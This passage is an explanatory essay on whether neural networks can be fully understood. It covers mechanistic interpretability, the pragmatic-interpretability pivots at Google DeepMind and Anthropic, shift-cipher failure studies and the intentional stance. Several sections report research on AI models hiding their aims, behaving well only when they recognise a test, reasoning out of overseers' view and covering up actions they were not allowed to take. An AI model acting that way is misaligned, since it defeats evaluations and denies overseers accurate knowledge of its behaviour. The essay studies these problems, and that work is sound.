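Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by having it print a few values as it runs. Each attempt reveals a little, and the programmer can easily misunderstand the program. With a proper debugger, the programmer can pause the program and inspect its state, and often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks the difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behavior. For example, a model might behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it is hiding other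 aims until it has more freedom.

His other main argument is that future models may be very different from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting which changes would break it. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works and doesn't know when the fix will fail.

Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. He sees the zero scores as a sign that the field has room to improve. But methods would also score zero if the goal were impossible, so their progress on the intermediate tests is better evidence of whether it can be reached.

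In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Each head had 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the explanation left out the layers of ordinary neurons. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with far smaller circuits, made up of about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a somewhat stricter test. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation over the model's whole range of training text, while the earlier work averaged only over examples of the task.

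However, Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. The gain shows that engineers can make networks more understandable, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained only to perform well. Gao guesses that his team's techniques will extend to existing models. Even in the new models, neurons picked at random were generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He proposes next building a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which would be a big step up from the tiny networks that researchers have already explained.

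A commenter on the post doubted that the goal makes sense for a large model, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, more than any person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for one question at a time would not fully solve the problem, since being certain of an answer also requires proof that nothing elsewhere in the model would change it. The commenter wasn't sure how the goal would differ from the pragmatic one if researchers settled for answers that are only likely.

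Gao had already conceded that full understanding "might not even be possible" and argued that the potential benefit justified the attempt. The comparison with software suggests another reply to the commenter. Probably nobody knows every line of a large operating system, but its maintainers can find out how any given part works, and most people would say that the maintainers understand the system. Researchers might one day understand a language model in this sense, and they would then have a real design explanation. But maintainers who understand an operating system this well still miss bugs, so such an explanation would not provide the guarantee that Olah hopes for.

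## The view that full understanding is unreachable or unnecessary

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever understand a large network even as well as maintainers understand an operating system. Others think full understanding might be possible but that partial answers to particular questions are worth more. Many people hold both opinions, but the evidence for each is different. Whether full understanding is possible depends on what training produces, while its value as a goal also depends on how soon researchers need results and what else they could do with their time.

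### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by contrasting a network's code with the trained network. Engineers can write the code for a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines, and they understand that code well enough to teach it. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

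They set a high standard for understanding. People who met it could write a strong Go player or image recognizer directly, without training it, in an intermediate language between the training code and the weights. This standard applies Jonas and Kording's test of building a replacement part to a whole network.

Whether such a program could be short depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has around 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves per game and 100 options per move, and people have mostly failed to condense good play into instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think that Go needs a great many rules, so a player who has learned a few of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest.

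A game that can be played in a vast number of ways can still have a simple solution. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and a simple formula gives perfect play however large the piles are. A task is hard to summarize only if it has few regularities that short rules can capture. Lillicrap and Kording think much of what people know has few such regularities. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

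Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a working system, people need a compact description from which they could build one that performs as well.
2. A network that performs well in a complicated domain has to contain most of the domain's details.
3. The details of domains such as images, language and Go do not fit into a compact description.
4. Therefore people cannot understand a network trained in these domains, although they can understand the recipe that produced it.

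The claim that the details don't compress is empirical. Lillicrap and Kording's evidence came from distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. By 2019, engineers could not easily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, below about 100,000 parameters, or 100 per category. Nobody could understand the smaller networks either. These results reflect the methods of 2019, and a better method might find a shorter description.

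Training sometimes makes a network simpler. Some small networks seem only to memorize their training examples for a long time, then suddenly begin to get new examples right, which researchers call grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's internal complexity usually falls at this point, which suggests that a general method has replaced memorized answers. But this can happen only where a general method exists, and no such method would produce the facts about balloons.

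Go is an awkward example for the argument because a network trained to play it can have a short description. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than any earlier program purely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. In principle, its weights are fully determined by the training code, the rules of Go and the random seed, which together are short. But to use this description, someone would have to repeat millions of games of training, and would end up with the same unlabeled weights. The premise about compression therefore has to concern descriptions that people can follow. Language models don't have a similarly short description, because it would have to include their enormous training text.

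Lillicrap and Kording also considered whether a brain could be described the way a gas can. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure predict its behavior. They doubted that anything similar would work for a brain, because gas atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. A rough description might still help predict something like eye movements, but they did not think it could perform the brain's harder tasks.

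They concluded that people might eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or that only a superhuman intelligence might. They also suggested looking for proofs that such understanding is impossible. Other researchers have since proved that some versions of the search for circuits are computationally hard.

### Terabytes and paragraphs

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more confident that the goal is out of reach. They class AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections, producing properties that a few components would not have. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who picks one of two similar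 parking spots often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice.

Their argument about length runs as follows:

1. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, which means about a paragraph, or a kilobyte of text.
2. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and much of that complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers.
3. A short explanation leaves those cases out, and they are often where the risks arise.
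4. Therefore no explanation of an advanced model is both short enough to use and complete enough to make the model safe.

This view rests on the empirical premise that so much of the model deals with exceptions. In support, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a kilobyte could replace a terabyte, which is a billion times larger, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

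Hinton's remark shows that people did not know such rules before they trained networks, but a trained network may still contain rules that people could learn from it. Nobody had written a good curve detector of the kind in InceptionV1, but Olah's team could set the weights of one by hand after studying the network's curve detectors.

### Long but organized

Both arguments assume that an explanation has to be short as a whole, which is too strict. No rule generates the numbers in a city's telephone directory, so nothing much shorter could replace it, but anyone can understand how it works and look up an entry. The maintainers of a large operating system can likewise study one part at a time, because the connections between its parts are limited.

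Lillicrap and Kording came close to this reply. They suggested that if a brain's workings do not compress, scientists could divide their account into compact principles and incompressible data, and they expected to find the principles in how the brain develops and learns. But the internal workings of a trained network might also divide this way. A short account could explain how the network stores and retrieves facts about objects, and a very long list could contain the facts, including those about balloons. The explanation would then be brief where it needs to be, in describing how the parts work.

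Training may not separate a network's parts this way, however, because it doesn't have to produce something people can maintain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to this kind of hope because it only assumes that there are reasoning steps people can grasp. The number of weights can't settle the disagreement, since a terabyte of weights could be well organized or tangled.

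The comparison with complex systems doesn't settle whether full understanding is reachable or necessary either. Organisms are complex systems, and biologists explained them through organs and cells, without starting from subatomic particles. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend using the discovery strategies of the life sciences to find out how the functions of trained AI systems are organized. They agree with the critics that studying a system piece by piece has so far failed to show how it works as a whole.

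The worry about exceptions is harder to answer. Olah agrees with the critics that a partial explanation cannot guarantee safety, but disagrees that a complete one is unreachable. A well-organized explanation would let researchers look up an exception they already suspected, but without that suspicion they might not know where to look.

### The field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also make a purely empirical argument. Companies and research institutes have spent millions of dollars on interpretability over a decade and a half, and each promising method has disappointed. Unless something has changed, the next one probably will too. They call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and conclude that planners should assume the approach will fail and give it fewer resources.

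Some of their examples are weaker evidence than others. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision, and a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. This is a serious failure, but saliency maps don't identify a network's parts or what those parts do, so it is weak evidence against reverse engineering.

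The cases from language models are more relevant. In 2021, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in BERT responded to, but on another set of sentences it responded most strongly to something different. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to handle one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed worse, so other parts had to be involved. Both explanations fitted the original data but failed on new inputs. Requiring explanations to make correct predictions is meant to catch such failures.

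A method's poor record is a better reason to spend less on it than to conclude that it can never work. The record can also go out of date. Cammarata, for example, now blames some of the best-known unreadable neurons on faults in an old architecture and on weak tools.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favor a top-down method called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their overall behavior after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that how the components are organized matters more than the components themselves. Representation engineering can show that a pattern has a causal role, but it does not explain how the model computes the pattern or how later layers use it. It identifies a part,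 but the tests for a design explanation also require an account of how the parts combine.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

On December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year the team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and had turned to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems whose solution would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

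Their own and other teams' progress toward the ambitious goal had disappointed them. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The rewritten activations never quite matched the originals, and the error showed no signs of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can also compensate, so the experiment can give a misleading picture of what the disabled part does. And models now work through long written reasoning, conversations and software tools, which makes the whole process far more complicated than predicting one token.

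The team's other reason was that newer models do things worth studying directly. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested for misaligned behavior before release. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated the difference between the activations produced by two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. Subtracting this difference, called a steering vector, made the model less aware of being in a test, and the rate rose to about 8%.

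Suppose two neurons have activations of 4 and 1 for the test prompt and 1 and 1 for the other prompt. The differences are 3 and 0. If a later prompt produces activations of 5 and 2, subtracting these differences leaves 2 and 2. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction.

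But the experiment did need some understanding. Subtracting a vector can have side effects, and a model might behave worse for reasons unrelated to awareness of the test. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is checking that an intervention works by suppressing that awareness. Knowing whether 8% is the model's true rate requires evidence about why the rate changed.

To avoid fooling itself, the team pairs each long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, with a proxy task that researchers can attempt now. If the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress the behavior in a current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would show whether they have learned anything. A proxy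 task can also mislead researchers, since a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly and miss any strategic deception.

So the team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and stopped using the accuracy of reconstructed activations as its main measure of progress. It made sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still thinks they are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. It kept working with models' internals and investigating why models behave as they do, with or without looking inside them.

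### Anthropic's change of direction

A year later, Lindsey announced a shift at Anthropic towards work that should affect safety within 18 months, for reasons closer to the company's immediate problems. The team stopped prioritizing its old program of breaking models down completely into interpretable components, and took up new research that describes models' thinking at several levels of abstraction.

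The newest models made interpretability more urgent. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators who want to know the reasoning behind a model's action have to examine its activations. A reliable answer about one incident is useful even if most of the model remains unexplained.

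The team still does basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes to new situations, and it still inspects activations. These changes affect which questions Anthropic tries to answer first. The need for quick answers would be just as great even if full decomposition were certain to succeed in 20 years.

### Priorities and possibility

Google DeepMind's announcement was also mainly about priorities. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work", and called reverse engineering one bet among several. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and especially value results within two to five, because AGI might arrive that soon. Someone confident that AGI was much further away could accept most of their evidence and still choose the longer project. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 survey of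 AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full-time on reverse engineering, and named Olah and Gao among them.

Nanda's view is more pessimistic than the team's announcement. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him saying in July 2025 that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He could not see a realistic way to understand enough of the mess inside models to give the robust guarantees some people want. This is a judgment about feasibility, and more time or money might not change it. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, summarized the alternative as detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other safety methods. That would be valuable for catching problems, but it falls well short of what Olah wants for a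 guarantee.

Some critics think choosing work by its expected payoff could make pessimism about full understanding self-fulfilling. A commenter on the team's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right, because modest improvements often depend on an earlier theory that nobody could have justified by its immediate uses.

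*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects to judging interpretability research by its task results, because interpretability methods then have to compete with simpler methods that don't examine the model's internals. The post argues that the research that survives will be whatever performs best, even if it produces no understanding. The steering vector is a good example, since it beat a more elaborate method at changing the model's behavior but doesn't explain how the model recognizes a test.

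Nanda and colleagues answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such task, which resembles the exercise that encouraged Amodei, researchers try to discover a hidden goal that others have trained into a model. In another, they predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving a user. These tasks are close to the requirement that an explanation predict what a network will do with new inputs. But a team could pass them by knowing a model's goals, without knowing which of its parts produce its behavior.

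## Explaining a network by its training or by its beliefs and goals

People can try to predict a model's behavior without examining its parts, either from what its makers trained it to do or from what it seems to believe and want. Biologists explain a heart by its history, since animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. People explain each other's behavior by beliefs and goals. Both methods take far less work than reverse engineering. If either could predict a model's mistakes as well as its successes, researchers would have less need to read its parameters.

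### Predicting mistakes from the objective

Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. Someone could have predicted this from how the two birds feed, without dissecting either. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, apply the same reasoning to language models and call it the teleological approach. They predict what will be hard for a model from the task and text it was trained on and from what its architecture can compute.

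A model that learns to predict the next word of internet text sees some tasks often and others rarely. Networks generally do better with more examples, so the model should do better on the common version of a task even when the rare version is no harder. McCoy and colleagues also expected models to favor answers that are likely as text, even when a question has only one right answer. To decode a message, for example, a model should look for the text with the highest value of

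P(code | text) × P(text)

The first factor is the probability that this text would produce the code, and the second is how common the text is. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is 1 for the right text and 0 for every other, so the second makes no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give wrong texts some weight. Suppose the first factor is 0.6 for the right text and 0.1 for a wrong one, but the wrong text is ten times as common, with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. The product is 0.0001 for the wrong text and 0.00006 for the right one, so the model answers wrongly. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave much as if it calculated these factors separately, not that it does so.

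They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, while tutorials often use a shift of 1 or Julius Caesar's shift of 3. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that this makes the ciphers useful for separating how common a task is from how complex it is.

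The team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news site in each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt always named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got about half right with a shift of 13 and under 3% with any of the remaining shifts. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and zero with every other shift. Some of GPT-4's wrong answers were fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

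To vary how likely the answer was, the researchers replaced some words in the news sentences with improbable ones, then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. The approach also predicted that there would be no such gap for numbers, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

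A good design explanation has to predict failures on new inputs, and McCoy and colleagues did this from the training recipe alone. But their explanation doesn't identify the network's parts, so it can't show how GPT-4 decodes a cipher with a shift of 3 or which weights an engineer would have to change to make it decode a shift of 2. It also predicts only which of two tasks will be harder, not how much harder, and even that prediction can be wrong. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text the team searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggested that GPT-4's training text might have a different mix of documents. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI had not published the training text.

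### What training for reasoning changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems in writing before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but it came back when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. Its accuracy also still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging on shift ciphers from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It wrote far more reasoning to decode a shift of 12 than a shift of 13, even where it was almost equally accurate on both.

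Later models closed more of the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts. GPT-4o, which lacks this kind of reasoning training, decoded about 80% when asked to work step by step. A score as high as o3-mini's leaves little room for any shift to be much harder than the others. However, the test used only seven-letter words from the most probable group, so it doesn't show whether o3-mini would also get unlikely answers right.

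McCoy and colleagues think that o1's results support their approach, because o1 was trained for reasoning and probably also on next-word prediction, and it showed signs of both. This is reasonable, but it makes the approach harder to test. One could attribute a new model's good performance on rare tasks to its reasoning training and poor performance to its next-word training. To predict the result, someone would need to know how strongly each stage had shaped the model, and the training recipe doesn't provide this.

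### Traits that nothing selected

Biologists have long argued over a similar problem. In a 1979 paper, Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits of organisms are by-products of how a body is built. They compared these traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches will get spandrels, although the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that the architect might seem to have planned the spaces for them. McCoy and colleagues cite the paper as a warning and don't expect a model's training goals to explain all its properties.

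The objection needs some adjustment for neural networks. Gradient descent changes each weight according to that weight's own effect on the penalty, which natural selection cannot do for each gene. So it is more accurate to say that a weight's value was selected than to say the same of many animal traits. But training scores the network only on its training examples, and whatever the weights do with other inputs is a by-product. For example, training did not select the wrong answer that the neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 gives for the inputs 5 and 4.

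Shift ciphers may provide an example in real models. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models from Google and Meta strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters are no evidence for any shift, but every model was biased toward some shifts, and the pattern of bias differed between models. All three were trained to predict text, so that objective alone can't explain the differences. Their training data or random starting weights might, or the biases may have no explanation in terms of purpose.

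### Following a network through training

AI researchers can save copies of a network throughout its training and see when a behavior appears, whereas biologists can rarely watch a trait evolve. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained each of three architectures from six random starting points and saved 73 copies per run, or 1,314 in all.

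These models, and others of different sizes with different training data, all went through the same phases, relying too heavily first on the frequencies of short runs of words and then on those of longer and longer runs. A model that uses only the frequencies of single words might continue "The capital of France is" with "the", because "the" is common everywhere. One that uses the frequencies of pairs would continue with a word that often follows "is", and only a longer run of words makes "Paris" the likely next word. This pattern helps explain why a partly trained model makes a particular kind of mistake, but it describes only the model's behavior, not which parts of the model produce it.

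In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a general mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare a network's changing parameters to an object moving through space, with the gradients acting as forces. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, results about infinitely large networks, and simple laws that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. They also cite progress in understanding the settings engineers choose, and patterns that recur across very different systems.

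One result already saves engineers work. In a standard setup, the best step size for gradient descent gets smaller as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. The theory separates the effect of width by writing the step size as

step size = base value × widthᶜ

and shows how to choose the exponent *c*, along with similar adjustments to other settings. The best base value then stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it with a small, cheap network and use it for a large one.

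Researchers trained image generators with different architectures and found that they produced nearly identical images when given the same random noise. This suggests that an explanation of what such a generator does should rely more on its training data than on the architecture its engineers chose.

Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to replace the study of individual mechanisms. It would mostly describe averages and totals, and they write that on its own it would be too low-level to show what anything in a network means. They expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. For instance, it could show when researchers are right to assume that features are directions or that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network, and it could explain why particular circuits form during training. They hope it will do for networks what the theory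 of evolution did for biology, which made little sense until it could explain how organisms came to be as they are.

Skeptics reply that people have worked on such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree that explaining a large language model from first principles will take a long time. Their list of open problems includes how to define a feature precisely and how to calculate in advance how quickly loss will fall as a model grows. The theory can already help engineers train networks, but it can't yet explain why a language model gave a particular answer.

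### When training misses its aim

McCoy and colleagues predicted unintended effects of training, but developers also need to know whether training will have the effects they want, especially when they train a model to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compared several ways of doing this with older Claude models. One test put the models in fictional dilemmas where they could misbehave. Training directly on similar cases improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model on the quite different task of advising people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

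All of this training had the same broad aim, so no one could have predicted from the aim which kind would carry over to new situations. Someone who judged by resemblance to the test would have wrongly expected the direct training to have the most general effect. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies models' internals, so it has a reason to stress the limits of other methods, but the failure of the direct training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments supports the same conclusion.

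These results are compatible with the success of the shift-cipher predictions, which depended on what models had seen many times in their training text. Developers choose examples hoping that a model will infer a particular lesson, but many different lessons can fit the same examples. An explanation by training is therefore more reliable when it starts from the examples than when it starts from the developers' reasons for choosing them.

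### Treating a language model as an agent

Most people who use a chatbot know little about its training. They predict its replies much as they would a person's, by considering what it knows and what they have asked it to do. Treating a hammer as an agent is useless. A programmer can predict ordinary software from the steps someone wrote for it, but nobody wrote the steps a language model follows, and knowing about its chips or layers rarely helps anyone write a better prompt. Researchers routinely discuss what models know, and test them with experiments that psychologists designed for people. On this view, the intentional stance is already the main tool for understanding language models, and people should use it openly.

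Frankish (2024) illustrates the argument in *What are large language models doing?* by describing a conversation with ChatGPT. He asked where the French novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was also in Berdychiv. When Frankish asked where Balzac's fan Sally should go to see the town where he married, it recommended Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that people could have predicted these replies only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married there. He makes no claim about how the model stores this. He adopts a theory, based on Dennett's, that having a belief means being disposed to respond in ways that would be appropriate if the belief were true.

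According to Frankish, the design stance lets us predict only that a chatbot will give a suitable reply. He compares this to using a chatbot in a language you don't understand, where you could expect its replies to fit your questions but could not say what they would be. This is true of the clock user's kind of design explanation. With a repairer's explanation, which would describe how the model stores and retrieves the place of a wedding, we could predict the particular reply and perhaps which wordings would make the model fail. Frankish's example shows that the intentional stance is more useful than the design explanations most people have, but not that it would be more useful than a complete one.

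Beliefs lead to action only when combined with desires, and Frankish finds almost no desires in a language model. Dennett's method attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. A language model does not have to keep itself alive, reproduce or cooperate with others, so Frankish sees no reason to think that it wants to inform or advise anyone. He attributes to it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by human standards, for example by being truthful and relevant. Similarly, an opponent can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys winning. Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one desire.

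He also considers whether the goal might be to predict the next word, which would bring the intentional stance closer to an explanation by training. But predicting the Balzac conversation this way would require attributing extremely detailed beliefs about word sequences. He thinks this would be no more useful than the design stance.

Frankish expects the objection that people might also be playing the chat game when they talk. He answers that their talk is connected to everything else they do, and that explaining all of it requires attributing many more desires to them. This reply worked better for the chatbots of 2024 than it does for AI agents that edit files and send messages. What these agents write is also connected to their other actions, which a desire to chat may not be enough to predict. By Frankish's own standard, such a system would have as many goals as people need to attribute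 to it to predict its behavior.

### Failures no rational agent would make

GPT-4 could decode messages with shifts of 1 and 3 but nearly always failed with a shift of 2. A person who could decode the first two would almost certainly manage the third. Anyone who took the intentional stance toward GPT-4 would therefore have credited it with knowing how shift ciphers work and expected it to succeed, whereas the explanation by training predicted the failure.

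A defender of the intentional stance could reply that GPT-4 believed it should count letters only for certain shifts, but this adds an exception after the fact and makes the explanation longer without helping anyone predict the next surprise. Frankish admits that models sometimes give incoherent answers that can't be interpreted as rational, and that in one of his trials ChatGPT said Balzac was married in Paris. He still thinks the stance is useful enough for prediction to be worthwhile. The progress from GPT-4 to o3-mini supports him to some extent, because assuming that models are rational leads to fewer errors as they become more competent.

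People also rely on a good deal of unstated background knowledge when they use the word "wants". They may say that a thermostat wants to keep a room warm, but they don't expect it to make plans as a person who wanted the same thing would, because they have learned what to expect of each. Language models are newer and less familiar, so people who treat them as agents may expect things of them that fit only humans.

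### The same behavior from different insides

Even a long record of successful predictions may not show that a belief explanation is correct. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 20th century. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and someone who assumed he could multiply would usually have predicted the right number of taps. Investigators then found that he did well only when the person asking knew the answer, because he was responding to small movements that people made without realizing it.

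Grzankowski also discusses the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks it up. Its replies would match an intelligent speaker's, but few people would call it intelligent. No real network could work entirely this way, because there are far too many possible conversations to store. Hans's method was real, however, and people needed careful experiments to discover it.

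Intelligent-looking behavior is better evidence of intelligence in a child or a crow than in a language model. There are biological reasons to expect a child's or a crow's brain to work somewhat like an adult human's, and much less reason to expect this of a language model. Grzankowski therefore criticizes Microsoft researchers who inferred from GPT-4's answers in 2023 that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence, and recommends looking at mechanisms instead.

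One of Grzankowski's examples is the circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, for filling in a missing name. If a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and stops just before naming the person John gave a bottle of milk to, the model correctly continues with "Mary". A person might reason that John is the one giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. The researchers concluded that the model finds the names, discards any that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. Grzankowski thinks this procedure shows no understanding of giving. Explaining the model's answer by the procedure or by an understanding of giving leads to the same prediction for this sentence, but to different predictions for a sentence whose meaning calls for the repeated name.

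Grzankowski's more encouraging example is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any information about the board. Researchers found activations that seemed to represent the position of the pieces. When they changed these activations to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. He draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an internal state represents something if the system came to use that state because it indicates that thing. If the Othello network's activations meet this standard, the network makes its predictions partly because of what those activations mean, and Grzankowski counts this as a real spark of intelligence.

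He also describes two imaginary models that screen mortgage applications, both of which reject every Hispanic applicant. One tracks an odd, irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and bases its decisions on it. Their decisions so far are identical, and both need to be shut down. But only the second has learned to discriminate by ethnicity, and the two could treat new applicants differently if that property stopped matching ethnicity.

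Grzankowski wants to keep psychological explanations alongside mechanical ones. If someone is waving a book around an office, a neuroscientist could describe the brain activity that moves the arm, while a friend could explain that there is a fly in the room. Both are good explanations, and they don't compete. To decide whether a model lies, for instance, people need to know what it represents as true and how that affects what it says.

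### Reading beliefs from the mechanism

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a research program of this kind in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude toward a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. "The door is locked" is a proposition, and a system might believe it, doubt it or want to make it true. Chalmers argues that these attitudes are central to explaining people and will probably be central to explaining AI. He proposes "thought logging", in which a tool would record an AI system's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change over time.

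Such a log would be more informative than a list of active features. A feature for doors and a feature for locks could both be active when a model believes that a door is locked, when it wants to lock the door, or when it is reading a story about a locksmith. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find out how the model combines the features and uses the result. A probe can check for a particular proposition, but only one that researchers have thought to look for. The model's written reasoning is in sentences, but it can omit or misrepresent the process that produced the answer.

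Thought logging requires both the design stance and the intentional stance. The design stance can show what an internal state responds to and how later parts of the network use it. Under the intentional stance, we call the state a belief or a goal because, together with the network's other attitudes, it makes the network's actions reasonable. Dennett's remark about the "loan of intelligence" also suggests that both stances are needed, since explaining a network by its beliefs assumes intelligence that we must then explain by mechanisms.

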